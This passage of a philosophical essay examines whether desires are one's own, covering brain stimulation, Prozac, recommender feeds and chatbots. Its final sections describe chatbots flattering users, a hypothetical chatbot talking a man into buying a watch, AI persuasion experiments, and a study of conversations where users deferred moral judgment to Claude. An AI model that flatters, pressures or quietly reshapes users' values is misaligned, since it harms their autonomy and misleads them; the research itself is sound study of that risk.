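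Chadha and Nichols have more trouble with secret implants, because they put no condition on how a desire became strong. Suppose a neuroscientist makes a violent man's patience so strong that it always overcomes his anger. This seems to count as self-control each time, just as it would for a monk who had practised for decades. Chadha and Nichols could accept this on the ground that both men have stopped hurting people. They could instead require the desire to have grown through practice, since the Buddhist texts describe a gradual training, but that would make their account partly historical.

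Cummiskey could distinguish the two men if the implanted patience doesn't respond to reasons. The man with the implanted patience might, for instance, remain patient while someone beats a child in front of him. But a better neuroscientist could give him patience that responds to reasons as well as the monk's does. Cummiskey would then have to treat the two men alike, much as Frankfurt treats Ann and Beth alike.

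### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

Chadha and Nichols can appeal to Buddhist values to judge what benefits a person, but most people aren't Buddhists. If we use the person's own values instead, we need to know which ones, since she will usually approve of an implanted value when she judges it by that same value. Other people could decide for her, but they may impose their own values.

Suppose the teenager's parents sincerely believe that he would be better off without his attraction to boys, and they find a clinic that offers to remove it. He could object that the attraction is part of who he is. It seems he could make this objection before anyone settles whether homosexuality is good or bad, and he would lose it if we stopped talking about authenticity.

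He would lose less than it seems. If the experiments are right, his parents will probably find his true self in his faith and so reject his premise. Someone who disowns his attractions, as the teenager did, can't use the objection at all. A right to refuse treatment would protect him better, and so would the evidence that people suffer when others try to change their sexuality. That evidence doesn't depend on where anyone locates the true self.

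A defender of the view could start from what nearly everyone counts as harm, such as pain and fear, and otherwise give great weight to the person's own opinion because she usually knows best what her life is like. But a cult member may sincerely say that she has never been happier. To explain why her opinion deserves less weight, the defender could ask whether she would still hold it if she understood how she came to it. This is close to Christman's and Colburn's tests, except that if her devotion fails the test, the defender concludes only that we shouldn't rely on her opinion of it, not that the devotion isn't hers.

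### Does insight need someone who has it?

The no-self theorist can reply that an insight is just one more event in the stream of mental events, if someone objects that an insight needs a self to have it. For example, a man feels envious, and a moment later a thought about what set off the envy occurs in the same stream and changes what he does next. On this view, the process doesn't require a separate self that observes both the envy and the thought.

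But it does matter that they occur in the same stream. If a therapist understands why the man is envious and he doesn't, her insight won't affect what he does until she tells him. So the view has to distinguish one person from another, and it needs enough continuity for a person to learn from what happened to them yesterday. Vasubandhu's causal stream provides both.

The view therefore keeps the weakest sense of "my desire", that it occurs in me. It gives up only the claim that some of my desires represent who I am and others don't. Some people will regret losing that distinction. Gunnarsson's Brasco might find that his two lives would do equal good and fully understand why each attracts him. If he still asks which life is really his, a defender of this view has to say that there is nothing left to find out.

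### The four desires judged by benefit and insight

The smoker's craving does harm, and the smoker understands it well enough. That is enough reason to resist it, without deciding whether it is alien. On Chadha and Nichols's account, the smoker shows self-control if the wish to quit prevails because of care for the children, since that care accords with Buddhist values. They would advise the smoker to think of a cigarette as one more dose of a drug rather than as ten pleasant minutes on the balcony. Noticing what triggers the craving may also help, but many smokers know exactly what triggers it and smoke anyway.

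The cellist's love of music is good for her and for the people who hear her play, and she knows how it began. A strict Buddhist might worry about how attached she is to it. The two years she spent resenting her lessons were bad for her, and her school should consider that before it makes other children take lessons. But those years are no reason for her to doubt her love of music now.

The sleeping man benefits from his desire to garden, but he doesn't know where it came from. Whoever altered his brain ought to tell him, and in most cases he would then have both the benefit and the insight. If the truth would spoil gardening for him, he can't have both, and anyone who holds this view needs to say which matters more. Specker Sullivan thinks insight is valuable in itself, so she has a reason to tell him even then. Someone who cares only about results might not tell him, but the benefit would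 then depend on his never finding out.

This approach is most useful to the man who wants a wristwatch. Even if there is no answer yet to whether the desire is his own, he can find out how it affects him. He could work out how many holidays he would have to give up to buy the watch, and notice whether he enjoys thinking about it or mostly feels that his present watch is shabby. He could also stop opening the app for a month and see whether he still wants one.

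## Brain stimulation and enhancement drugs

Deep brain stimulation uses implanted electrodes to relieve the stiffness, slowness and shaking of Parkinson's disease. Occasionally it also changes what a patient wants. Doctors can then alter the patient's desires by adjusting the current, which allows a more dramatic comparison than when a man stops opening an app for a month to find out whether he still wants a wristwatch.

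### The Dutch patient

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man who had received brain electrodes for Parkinson's disease three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's left him bedridden, and they found no setting that avoided both problems.

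He could therefore live either in a nursing home, clear-headed but unable to get out of bed, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks. His doctors considered him competent to choose when he wasn't being stimulated, so they relied on what he said then. He chose the psychiatric ward and was legally committed there in accordance with his wishes.

The patient probably wanted the treatment both when he was manic and when he was bedridden. He chose a life of mania while clear-headed, and would presumably have been glad of that choice while manic. We may therefore not need to decide which state showed the real man to know whether he wanted the treatment.

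This doesn't make the desires he had while manic authentic. When he was clear-headed, he wanted to be able to move, but he need not have wanted to spend money he didn't have. Someone who takes a painkiller that makes him irritable doesn't thereby endorse shouting at his children. By agreeing to be committed to the ward, the patient accepted that others might stop him from doing what he would later want. Who should decide about the treatment is therefore a separate question from which of the resulting desires are the patient's own.

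The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the man may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic with it and alienated without it. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this is speculation without testimony from the patient. He may instead have simply hated being stuck in bed. The philosopher Walter Glannon saw the case as a paradox about autonomy, because the man made an autonomous decision that would take away his capacity to make later ones.

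### Which state's wishes count?

Pugh and colleagues, who hold that a person's true self consists of coherent values and rational beliefs, give a reason to prefer what a patient says without stimulation. They distinguish treatments that give people inauthentic traits from those that give them inauthentic values. A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease began to insist on sex with his partner after surgery. Once satisfied, he returned to normal and had to face his inability to control urges he didn't want. Since he still had his own values, he could judge whether the relief from his symptoms was worth having these urges.

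Other patients become apathetic. One of them may want to keep the stimulation on only because he no longer cares about the harm it has done him. Pugh and colleagues would give his preference much less weight, especially if he said something different when the stimulation was off. By the same reasoning, the Dutch doctors were right to ask their patient while he was clear-headed, since mania may have changed the values he would have used to judge it.

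Nyholm and O'Neill's view that we can assess authenticity at a single moment is harder to defend in the Dutch patient's case. Their view is most persuasive for someone who has had obsessive-compulsive disorder for years. Her obsessions fit her life story, but she may be truer to herself without them. The Dutch patient might have expressed one set of values on Monday with strong stimulation and another on Tuesday without it. If only the present counts, we can't use his values on one day to judge his values on the other. Nyholm and O'Neill could reply that people express their true selves more fully when they are functioning better. But the patient functioned badly in both states, since he was manic with stimulation and couldn't leave his bed without it.

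Leuenberger thinks authentic people have accurate and coherent stories about themselves. In *Losing Meaning*, she discusses patients who insist they haven't changed when their families say they have. If the families are right, these patients' stories are inaccurate, which counts against their authenticity even if they feel fine. Other patients think stimulation has restored an earlier, more energetic self. In their stories, the disease was the outside influence, so what they do under stimulation may mean more to them. When clear-headed, the Dutch patient could truthfully say he was accepting mania to be able to move, but he might not have been able to keep telling this story once he was manic.

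The physicians Matthis Synofzik and Thomas Schlaepfer argued in 2008 that the important question is whether a personality change caused by stimulation is good or bad from the patient's own perspective, not whether the change occurs. Leentjens and the ethicists Horstkötter and de Wert took a similar position in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017). They point out that nearly everyone has to revise their life story at some point, for instance after a divorce or the death of a partner, and they recommend asking whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating.

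This advice is sensible if the patient has only one perspective, but the Dutch patient had two. Patients can also be unaware that anything is wrong. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's disease who developed hypomania, a milder form of mania. They moved much better and complained of no side effects, but their families reported harmful behaviour. The hypomania went away when doctors readjusted the stimulation.

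The clear-headed man's wishes seem to deserve priority because he could understand and compare both lives, and the manic man probably couldn't. This reason doesn't depend on a persisting self or on the clear-headed man being the real one.

Parkinson's disease can also affect mood and thinking, so a patient's judgment may be distorted even when the stimulation is off. Almost a quarter of patients already have mild cognitive impairment at diagnosis, according to *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*. If the Dutch patient had been severely depressed without stimulation, his doctors would have had less reason to rely on what he told them while it was off.

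Even on Parfit's view, the manic man was unlikely to be literally a different person from the clear-headed man, so this is a weak reason to deny that the clear-headed man had the right to send him to a psychiatric ward. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, explains that for Parfit, strong connectedness from one day to the next requires only half as many direct psychological connections as hold over a day in nearly every actual life. Stimulation rarely comes close to breaking half of those connections. The manic man presumably still spoke Dutch, recognized his relatives and remembered his childhood.

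### What patients report

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to a 2006 French study by Schüpbach and colleagues, who assessed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and interviewed them again 18 to 24 months later. The patients moved much better and reported a better quality of life, but their social adjustment did not improve. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts. Pugh quotes a patient who said, "I do not feel like myself anymore," and Richter quotes others who compared themselves to a robot and an electric doll.

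Philosophers may have relied too heavily on these striking remarks. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found very few first-hand studies to support the common claim that stimulation changes people's personality, identity or self. In their abstract, they suggest the debate may be a "speculative neuroethics bubble". They still consider the changes patients experience a critical ethical concern.

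The literature hasn't become much less speculative since. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review of ten years of work, covers 77 publications. Of these, 65 were commentaries, literature reviews or similar papers, ten were interview studies, and only two contained quantitative data.

The causes of the changes are also hard to identify. Pugh mentions disease progression and the "burden of normality", the difficulty of adjusting to life as a healthier person. A small 2025 study, *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, included 17 participants with electrodes and 15 with a pump that delivers the drug levodopa. Patients and their relatives agreed that the patients had become less conscientious and more neurotic (more prone to negative feelings), though the extent varied between treatments.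 Since nearly half of the participants had no electrodes, stimulation probably can't explain the whole pattern.

Many patients report feeling more like themselves after deep brain stimulation, rather than estranged from themselves. In *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, which draws on ten interviews, a man called Dean says, "I'm back to me again." The participants in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* also tended to feel this way. One cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

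Depression can make people seem unlike themselves before they have any surgery. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* quotes a caregiver who remembered a woman as independent and fiery, but said she had become passive and didn't make decisions. If stimulation made her fiery again, her family might well say she was herself again.

*Becoming more oneself* compares the effects of stimulation on people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and people with Parkinson's disease. Both groups report approaching others more directly, expressing their opinions more freely, and being more irritable and impatient. Yet most of the interviewed patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt that they had become more themselves, whereas Schüpbach's patients, who had Parkinson's, seemed to feel less like themselves.

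This may be partly because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have the surgery to change how they think, feel and behave, while people with Parkinson's disease mainly want to move more easily. Someone who has always wished to be less anxious can easily regard her new boldness as her own. This fits the experiments in which people credited the true self with changes they approved of. It fits the coherence account equally well, because her boldness agrees with what she already valued.

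*Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery*, a 2025 review, describes surgery as relieving symptoms that obscure a patient's authentic identity. It gives examples of what patients say, such as "now I can choose without OCD deciding for me". But a patient who says this may be describing relief and better control, and need not mean that the illness had hidden another self.

Some patients may have more pressing concerns than who they really are. In *Beyond the Numbers*, a 2026 study of stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, one participant mentions finishing school and getting a job, and another says they would probably be dead without the treatment.

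Drastic personality changes seem to be rare. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* describes changes in personality and identity as usually mild and temporary. But interview studies are small, and patients can't report changes they don't notice. According to Pugh, Bluhm and colleagues argue that mania raises different kinds of concern from the ordinary difficulties of adjusting to treatment. If so, we can't infer much from the Dutch patient about what most people with electrodes go through.

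### Prozac and the better personality

Most people with brain electrodes are ill and want relief, while other people take drugs because they want a different personality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) explains that philosophers usually define enhancement as a biomedical change that improves someone beyond what health requires. The same ankle operation can therefore treat an injured cyclist or enhance a healthy one.

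The distinction between treatment and enhancement can be arbitrary. In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) compares two equally short children, one who lacks growth hormone and one who simply has short parents. If both receive the hormone, only the first counts as getting treatment. Two people might also take the same antidepressant and become equally outgoing, although only one of them had qualified as depressed. It would be strange if the diagnosis alone made one person's new love of parties authentic and the other's alien.

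The American psychiatrist Peter Kramer described such changes in *Listening to Prozac* (1993). He prescribed the antidepressant Prozac to a woman he called Tess. She had looked after her younger siblings through a hard childhood and had unhappy affairs with married men. She became confident and sociable on the drug. Some months after she stopped taking it, she told Kramer, "I'm not myself." DeGrazia reports that several of Kramer's patients felt fully like themselves only on Prozac.

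Tess had been on the drug for only a few months and had been much less confident for most of her life. If her true self were the personality she had had the longest, she would have been wrong about which one was hers. But she may have meant that the confident Tess was the person she wanted to be, or that she could act on her own wishes only when she was less anxious. Either could be true even if she had not discovered a hidden self.

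The bioethicist Carl Elliott thought it would be worrying if Prozac gave someone a better personality, because the new personality wouldn't be their own. He saw a conflict in American life between creating oneself and being true to who one already is. For example, someone who moves to the city and forgets the people back on the farm seems guilty of a kind of bad faith. The US President's Council on Bioethics similarly warned in 2003 that people who use biotechnology to improve themselves risk "turning into someone else".

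DeGrazia thinks that much of this worry comes from an ambiguity:

1. The drug alters a person's identity.
2. Altering a person's identity is highly problematic.
3. Therefore the drug is highly problematic.

The first premise is true if "identity" means narrative identity, because someone who becomes more confident will see herself differently. But the second is safe to assume only if "identity" means numerical identity. It would have been terrible if Prozac had destroyed Tess and replaced her with somebody else, but it didn't, since she remembered her life before the drug.

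A follower of Parfit would accept this diagnosis but care more about psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, than about numerical identity. A drug that replaced most of someone's memories, values and intentions overnight would be bad in roughly the way death is, even if the same human being woke up. So Elliott's worry makes sense for extreme changes, but Tess's change was much smaller.

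### Are some traits off limits?

Elliott could say instead that some traits are so central to a person that changing them is wrong, even though she survives the change. DeGrazia tests this with a character called Chris, who is anxious and constantly second-guesses himself. After years of psychotherapy, he wants to become more outgoing with the help of an antidepressant.

DeGrazia points out that psychotherapy often aims at this kind of change and that people generally applaud it, as they do when someone works at being less cynical or less shy. So changing a person's personality or way of coping with worry seems permissible. DeGrazia makes similar arguments about intelligence and the need for sleep. He is less sure about ageing, and admits he doesn't know how to determine whether we may abolish it altogether.

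He also accepts some limits. It would be bad to become happy by losing touch with reality. A modest and sincere man who doesn't stand out at receptions may be better left as he is, because his modesty is connected with his virtues. But these are reasons against particular changes, and they don't show that personality should never be changed.

Even if it's permissible for Chris to change his personality, the new one may not be his own. According to Pugh and colleagues, DeGrazia thinks a project of self-creation is authentic if it is honest and autonomous. It is autonomous if the person chooses it because she prefers it, she identifies with this preference, and her identification doesn't result mainly from influences that she would find alienating on careful reflection. Chris seems to meet these conditions, but he might not if he wanted to be outgoing only because his employer had spent years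 telling him that quiet people were worthless.

The bioethicist Leon Kass objected instead to the means. He argued that education and practice work through "speech and deeds" that the learner can understand, whereas a drug acts on someone who plays no role in what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Frances Kamm replies that people can reflect and deliberate before they decide to take the drug. Chris, for example, had thought about his anxiety for years.

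But the drug may have effects other than the one he took it for. Suppose he becomes less anxious, as he hoped, but also stops caring about his sister, whom he used to ring every Sunday because he worried about her. A historical account could count the calm as his own because he chose it, and the indifference as alien because he didn't, even though the same drug produced both. Consenting to an intervention therefore doesn't make every resulting desire authentic, as the Dutch patient's debts also suggest.

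### Self-discovery and self-creation without a self

Even if there were a persisting self, it would not give Elliott a reason to protect Tess's old personality over her new one, because the same self would have had both. He could appeal to her history instead. Her old personality grew out of decades of experience, whereas the new one appeared soon after she started taking a drug. A reductionist can accept that the two personalities have different kinds of causal history. Elliott would still need to explain why the older one has more authority, and it's hard to see why a difficult childhood should give it any.

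Self-creation, as DeGrazia describes it, needs only present attitudes that bring about later ones in roughly the way the person intended, though the term may seem to imply a self that does the creating. Hansel, for example, changed himself in this way without a drug, by conditioning himself to enjoy his work. DeGrazia thinks that people are essentially living animals, but he says his argument doesn't depend on this view.

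Other philosophers have tried to accommodate both self-discovery and self-creation. Neil Levy, whom Pugh and colleagues quote, thinks that people have no fixed essence, but do have talents and dispositions that suit them better for some activities than for others. He thinks they can change profoundly, though change is "difficult and always only partial". The bioethicist Erik Parens argued in *Authenticity and Ambivalence* (2005) that critics of enhancement tend to start from gratitude for what we have been given, while its supporters tend to start from our power to create. He thought that most people are drawn to both views.

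Both ideas are compatible with the no-self view, because a disposition can be a lasting pattern in a stream of events. But Buddhists might be wary of both ideals, since someone protecting an old self or building a new one is still preoccupied with herself.

Neither Levy nor Parens offers a rule for when to accept a trait and when to change it. In Tess's case they may not need one. By taking the drug, she learned what she was like when she was less afraid, and could then decide whether to go on living that way. It would be harder to advise a man whose medication made him content with a job he had always thought pointless. He could say that he had discovered how little he needed to be happy, or that he had lost something he cared about.

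### Before and after an intervention

Nearly everyone thinks doctors need a patient's consent, but they give different reasons. On Frankfurt's account, consent doesn't affect whether the resulting desires are authentic, so doctors need it only because the brain is the patient's. For Pugh and colleagues, and for Korsgaard, consent also helps make the change the patient's own.

A patient can consent to a change in her personality only if she knows it might happen. Thomson and colleagues interviewed 11 patients in Australia and their caregivers before surgery and again nine months later. According to the summary in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, they seemed to have limited awareness of the risk of personality change.

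Reversibility matters most on Mele's account, because whether someone is compelled to have a value depends partly on whether she can shed it. People can stop taking a pill whenever they like, but Leentjens and colleagues note that patients with electrodes largely depend on their doctors to change the settings. Switching the device off doesn't always reverse its effects, either. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 64-year-old man whose mania continued after the stimulation stopped, apparently the first such case in the medical literature. On Frankfurt's account, a change needn't be reversible if the patient endorses it. A defender of the benefit view would prefer a reversible change, in case the result is bad.

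Colburn and Christman both judge a desire partly by how the person would respond to learning its cause, which gives doctors a reason to explain an intervention after carrying it out. Specker Sullivan would also want an explanation, because she values insight. If Chris's doctor tells him that the drug may have dulled his concern for other people, he can ask himself why he no longer rings his sister. He might decide that he had worried too much and that it annoyed her. Or he might find no reason for neglecting her and ask for a lower dose.

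Most of the positions also give some weight to later endorsement, though patients can endorse a change too early. The 64-year-old man and his family had welcomed a lasting change in his mood. Clinically significant symptoms appeared only after his doctors activated another electrode contact nine months after the surgery. It therefore makes sense to ask patients more than once whether they endorse a change and, as Pugh and colleagues suggest, to ask both with and without stimulation. Leuenberger requires an accurate story, which is a reason to ask relatives too, as the two patients with hypomania show. But relatives can have their own reasons for disliking a change, like the husband whose wife started to travel alone.

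Patients can also leave instructions in advance. Richter thinks these could help when someone is no longer able to decide, as in an untreatable manic state. But he argues that if a patient's personality has merely changed, removing the device against her will would be too intrusive, even if she had asked for this before the surgery. Someone who follows Bratman might give the earlier instructions more weight, because they connect her present decisions with her past ones. Richter seems right as long as she still understands what she is refusing, since Bratman also allows people to revise their plans.

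Most of these positions would give little weight to the Dutch patient's approval of his choice while he was manic. To check whether he still endorsed it, his doctors would have had to turn down the stimulation and leave him bedridden until his judgement returned. He could have told them, before his commitment began, how often he wanted them to do this.

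## How AI systems change what people want

The man who wants a wristwatch can't find out what he would want now if he had never installed the app, even if he stops opening it. What he did last month also affects what the app shows him today. Chatbots influence people differently, by talking to them.

### How a feed picks the next clip

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes four stages in which a platform chooses what to show a user, following an account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The platform first removes or flags items that break its rules. It then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that could plausibly interest this user. Next it scores each of these. Last, it adjusts the order, for instance so that one person's posts don't fill the screen.

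The score, in the simplified formula that Brown quotes, is:

V = P(like) + 3P(comment) + 10P(share) + 4T − 6P(fake account) − 7P(low-quality news) − 10P(clickbait)

P(like) is the system's estimate of the probability that the user will like the item, and T is its estimate of how long the user will spend on it. The first four terms predict engagement. The last three lower the score of items that are probably of a kind the platform wants to show less. The numbers are weights, so a share counts ten times as much as an equally likely "like".

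Suppose the feed is ranking a cooking clip and a watch clip, measures T in minutes, and applies no penalties. For the cooking clip, it estimates a 20% chance that the man will like it, a 2% chance that he will comment, a 1% chance that he will share it, and a watch time of 18 seconds. For the watch clip, the chances are 5%, 1% and 1%, and the estimated watch time is 30 seconds. The cooking clip scores 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.56, and the watch clip scores 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.1 + 2 = 2.18. The watch clip comes first, although he is four times as likely to like the cooking clip. An estimated 10% chance that the watch clip was clickbait would lower its score by a full point and put it second, but the formula has no term for whether he would be glad to want a watch.

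The estimates come mostly from past behaviour. Roughly, the system bases them on how similar users responded to similar items, and it measures similarity between users mainly by what they have done before. When the man lingers on a watch clip, the system raises its estimates for clips like it and shows him more of them, which gives him more chances to linger. He can't linger on a clip about bicycles if none ever appears. After a year, much of the behaviour the system learns from is a response to its earlier recommendations.

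This loop could give him a new desire, or it could find a taste he already had. A man who had always loved small machines might leave the same viewing record, so the record alone can't show that the feed changed what he wants.

### How a chatbot works on someone

A feed selects from existing content, whereas a chatbot writes a reply to what the user has just said. Suppose the man tells a chatbot that he would like the watch but worries about the price. The chatbot tells him how well such watches resell. When he objects that he would scratch it, the chatbot explains how cheaply a jeweller can polish the case and adds that he obviously has an eye for craftsmanship. He asks whether he should buy the watch, and the chatbot says yes and drafts a message to his wife. Each answer helps shape his view of the purchase before he asks the next question.

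Over months, a user's relationship with a chatbot can add to the effect. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out that many chatbots talk about themselves in the first person, mirror the user's feelings and remember earlier conversations. They argue that the harm usually lies in a pattern of exchanges, such as many small affirmations that each look harmless but gradually make a delusion more coherent. The paper is conceptual, so it explains how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

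Developers also train chatbots partly on people's reactions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common method is to build a model that predicts which replies people prefer, then train the chatbot towards replies that score well. This can encourage flattery, because people often prefer to hear that they are right. The method resembles the feed's reliance on clicks, since most such data record what people like at the moment rather than what they are glad of a year later.

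### Four things that can change

It is easy to say that an app "changed" the man without saying what changed:

- His behaviour changes if he used to watch clips for ten minutes a day and now watches for an hour.
- His beliefs change if he comes to think that expensive watches hold their value.
- His desires change if he comes to want an expensive watch.
- His second-order desires change if he used to hope he would never care about such things and is now glad that he does.

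Any of these can happen without the others. He might keep viewing clips for an hour because the next one starts automatically, and he might believe that watches hold their value without wanting one. A new belief can also create a desire. If he wants the watch only as an investment, he will stop wanting it when he learns how little dealers really pay, though he will want money as much as before. If he still wants the watch after learning this, more than his beliefs has changed.

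On Frankfurt's account, changes in how people regard their own desires matter most, because a feed that made an unwilling smoker content to be a smoker would make the craving the smoker's own desire.

### Brown's argument about clicks

For Brown, authenticity has several dimensions. One, which he calls volitional alignment, is acting on the desires one endorses on reflection. He calls these second-order desires, but he uses the term more loosely than Frankfurt does, since they needn't be about other desires. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but, deep down, wants to paint.

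He argues that feeds frustrate second-order desires by design because they learn from clicks, likes and viewing time, which are poor evidence of what people endorse. He borrows a point from the economist Amartya Sen. If you see someone light a cigarette, you can't tell whether she is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Similarly, when someone skips one video and spends twelve seconds on another, the system records the same twelve seconds whether he enjoyed the second video, hated it, thought it a waste of time, or stopped scrolling because his wife spoke to him.

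A feed that learns from what people watch could harm a smoker who wants to quit. The craving makes the smoker linger on clips of people smoking, which gives the feed better and better evidence of the craving. The wish to quit may leave no trace except that the smoker sometimes closes the app.

Brown also cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Seventy-eight per cent set such limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they want to. But the experiment measured behaviour and revealed a second-order desire that people seem to have had already, so it doesn't show that their phones gave them any new desire.

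The step from "poor evidence" to "frustrates" in Brown's argument is weak. A signal that is poor evidence of what people endorse will still sometimes lead the feed to show them things they are glad to see, so how often it fails to do so is an empirical question. A second difficulty is that a company could bring about volitional alignment by making its users approve of scrolling all evening. Brown could answer that people should base the desires they endorse on an accurate idea of what would make them flourish, which is close to his other dimension, self-understanding.

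### What a feed can teach someone about herself

Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it called "sapphic". Brown thinks a feed can be useful in the way a perceptive friend is, by showing a person whom she behaves like.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms tell us what is in our own minds. He thinks you shouldn't just accept a wristband's report that you are angry, because what you believe and want is up to you, and the device is only generalizing from other people. Brown replies that House didn't defer to anything, since she answered for herself the question that the recommendations raised.

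People can be wrong about why a feed shows them certain posts. Brown imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim and keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives. The feed is actually responding mainly to her address, in a part of London where many Muslims live, so she is trying to get rid of a trait she doesn't have.

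The loop also limits what the wristwatch man can learn about himself from his history, because a large share of watch clips is weak evidence if the feed was offering him little else. House's recommendations were better evidence about her to the extent that they were based on things she had sought out.

Brown accepts that people partly construct their desires, sometimes only when asked about them, so House need not have uncovered a desire she had had since birth. She could learn from the feed about a pattern in her behaviour, which doesn't depend on a persisting self.

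Brown wants platforms to ask users what they want to see and to tell them which similarities a recommendation is based on. He notes that these aims can conflict. If House had needed to request all her music, she probably wouldn't have asked for a sapphic playlist.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers can test Brown's claim about clicks by asking people about what a feed shows them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see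 tweets like each one.

They rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). But among political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left people feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents.

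So clicks were a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for politics. This supports Brown in part. If ranking by engagement always worked against people's stated wishes, they wouldn't have preferred the ranked tweets. Wanting to see a tweet is also only a rough stand-in for a second-order desire. Someone can say she wants to see angry tweets about the other party and still wish she didn't enjoy them.

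When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, there was less anger and roughly the same hostility towards the other political side, but there were fewer tweets from that side. Asking people what they want can therefore reinforce desires they might question if they thought longer.

The study compared two lists at one moment, so it couldn't show whether years of ranking had changed anybody's preferences. It notes that people tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them, so the ranking may have influenced even the chronological list. It also cites experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. Those experiments measured how people felt about their opponents, not what they wanted for themselves.

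### Arguments and donations

The best evidence about chatbots concerns what they can do when instructed to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. For comparison, other participants had an unrelated chat.

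In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 14 points further than the unrelated chat did. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved people about 8 points further. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

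These ratings measure attitudes. Agreeing that the government should do something may involve wanting it done, but the questions didn't separate the two.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, so people who already wanted to help may have given more because they came to believe that a small gift was worth making, rather than because they had gained a new desire to help children.

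Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. The donation result shows no sign of a lasting desire, though one conversation may be a poor test of what daily use would do.

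### How to tell whether a value is the user's own

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Other Claude models classified the conversations, and the researchers did not see the text. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit those values. By "values" they mean deep principles that guide someone across many situations, which they think each person has to discover for herself. In one of their examples, a person understands that a forest matters ecologically, but a chatbot pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking economic needs should come first.

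A transcript seldom shows what someone valued beforehand, so the researchers rated mainly the *potential* for distortion. For value judgments, they gave a conversation the lowest rating if the chatbot helped the user clarify her own values, and the highest if she systematically left moral judgment to the chatbot. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for this kind of distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. In these, users asked questions like "am I wrong" and accepted the chatbot's verdict that a partner was "toxic".

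To count actual distortion, the researchers looked for signs of it in what users said, such as regret. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said "it wasn't me". The researchers found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%, but no distorted value judgments in this sample.

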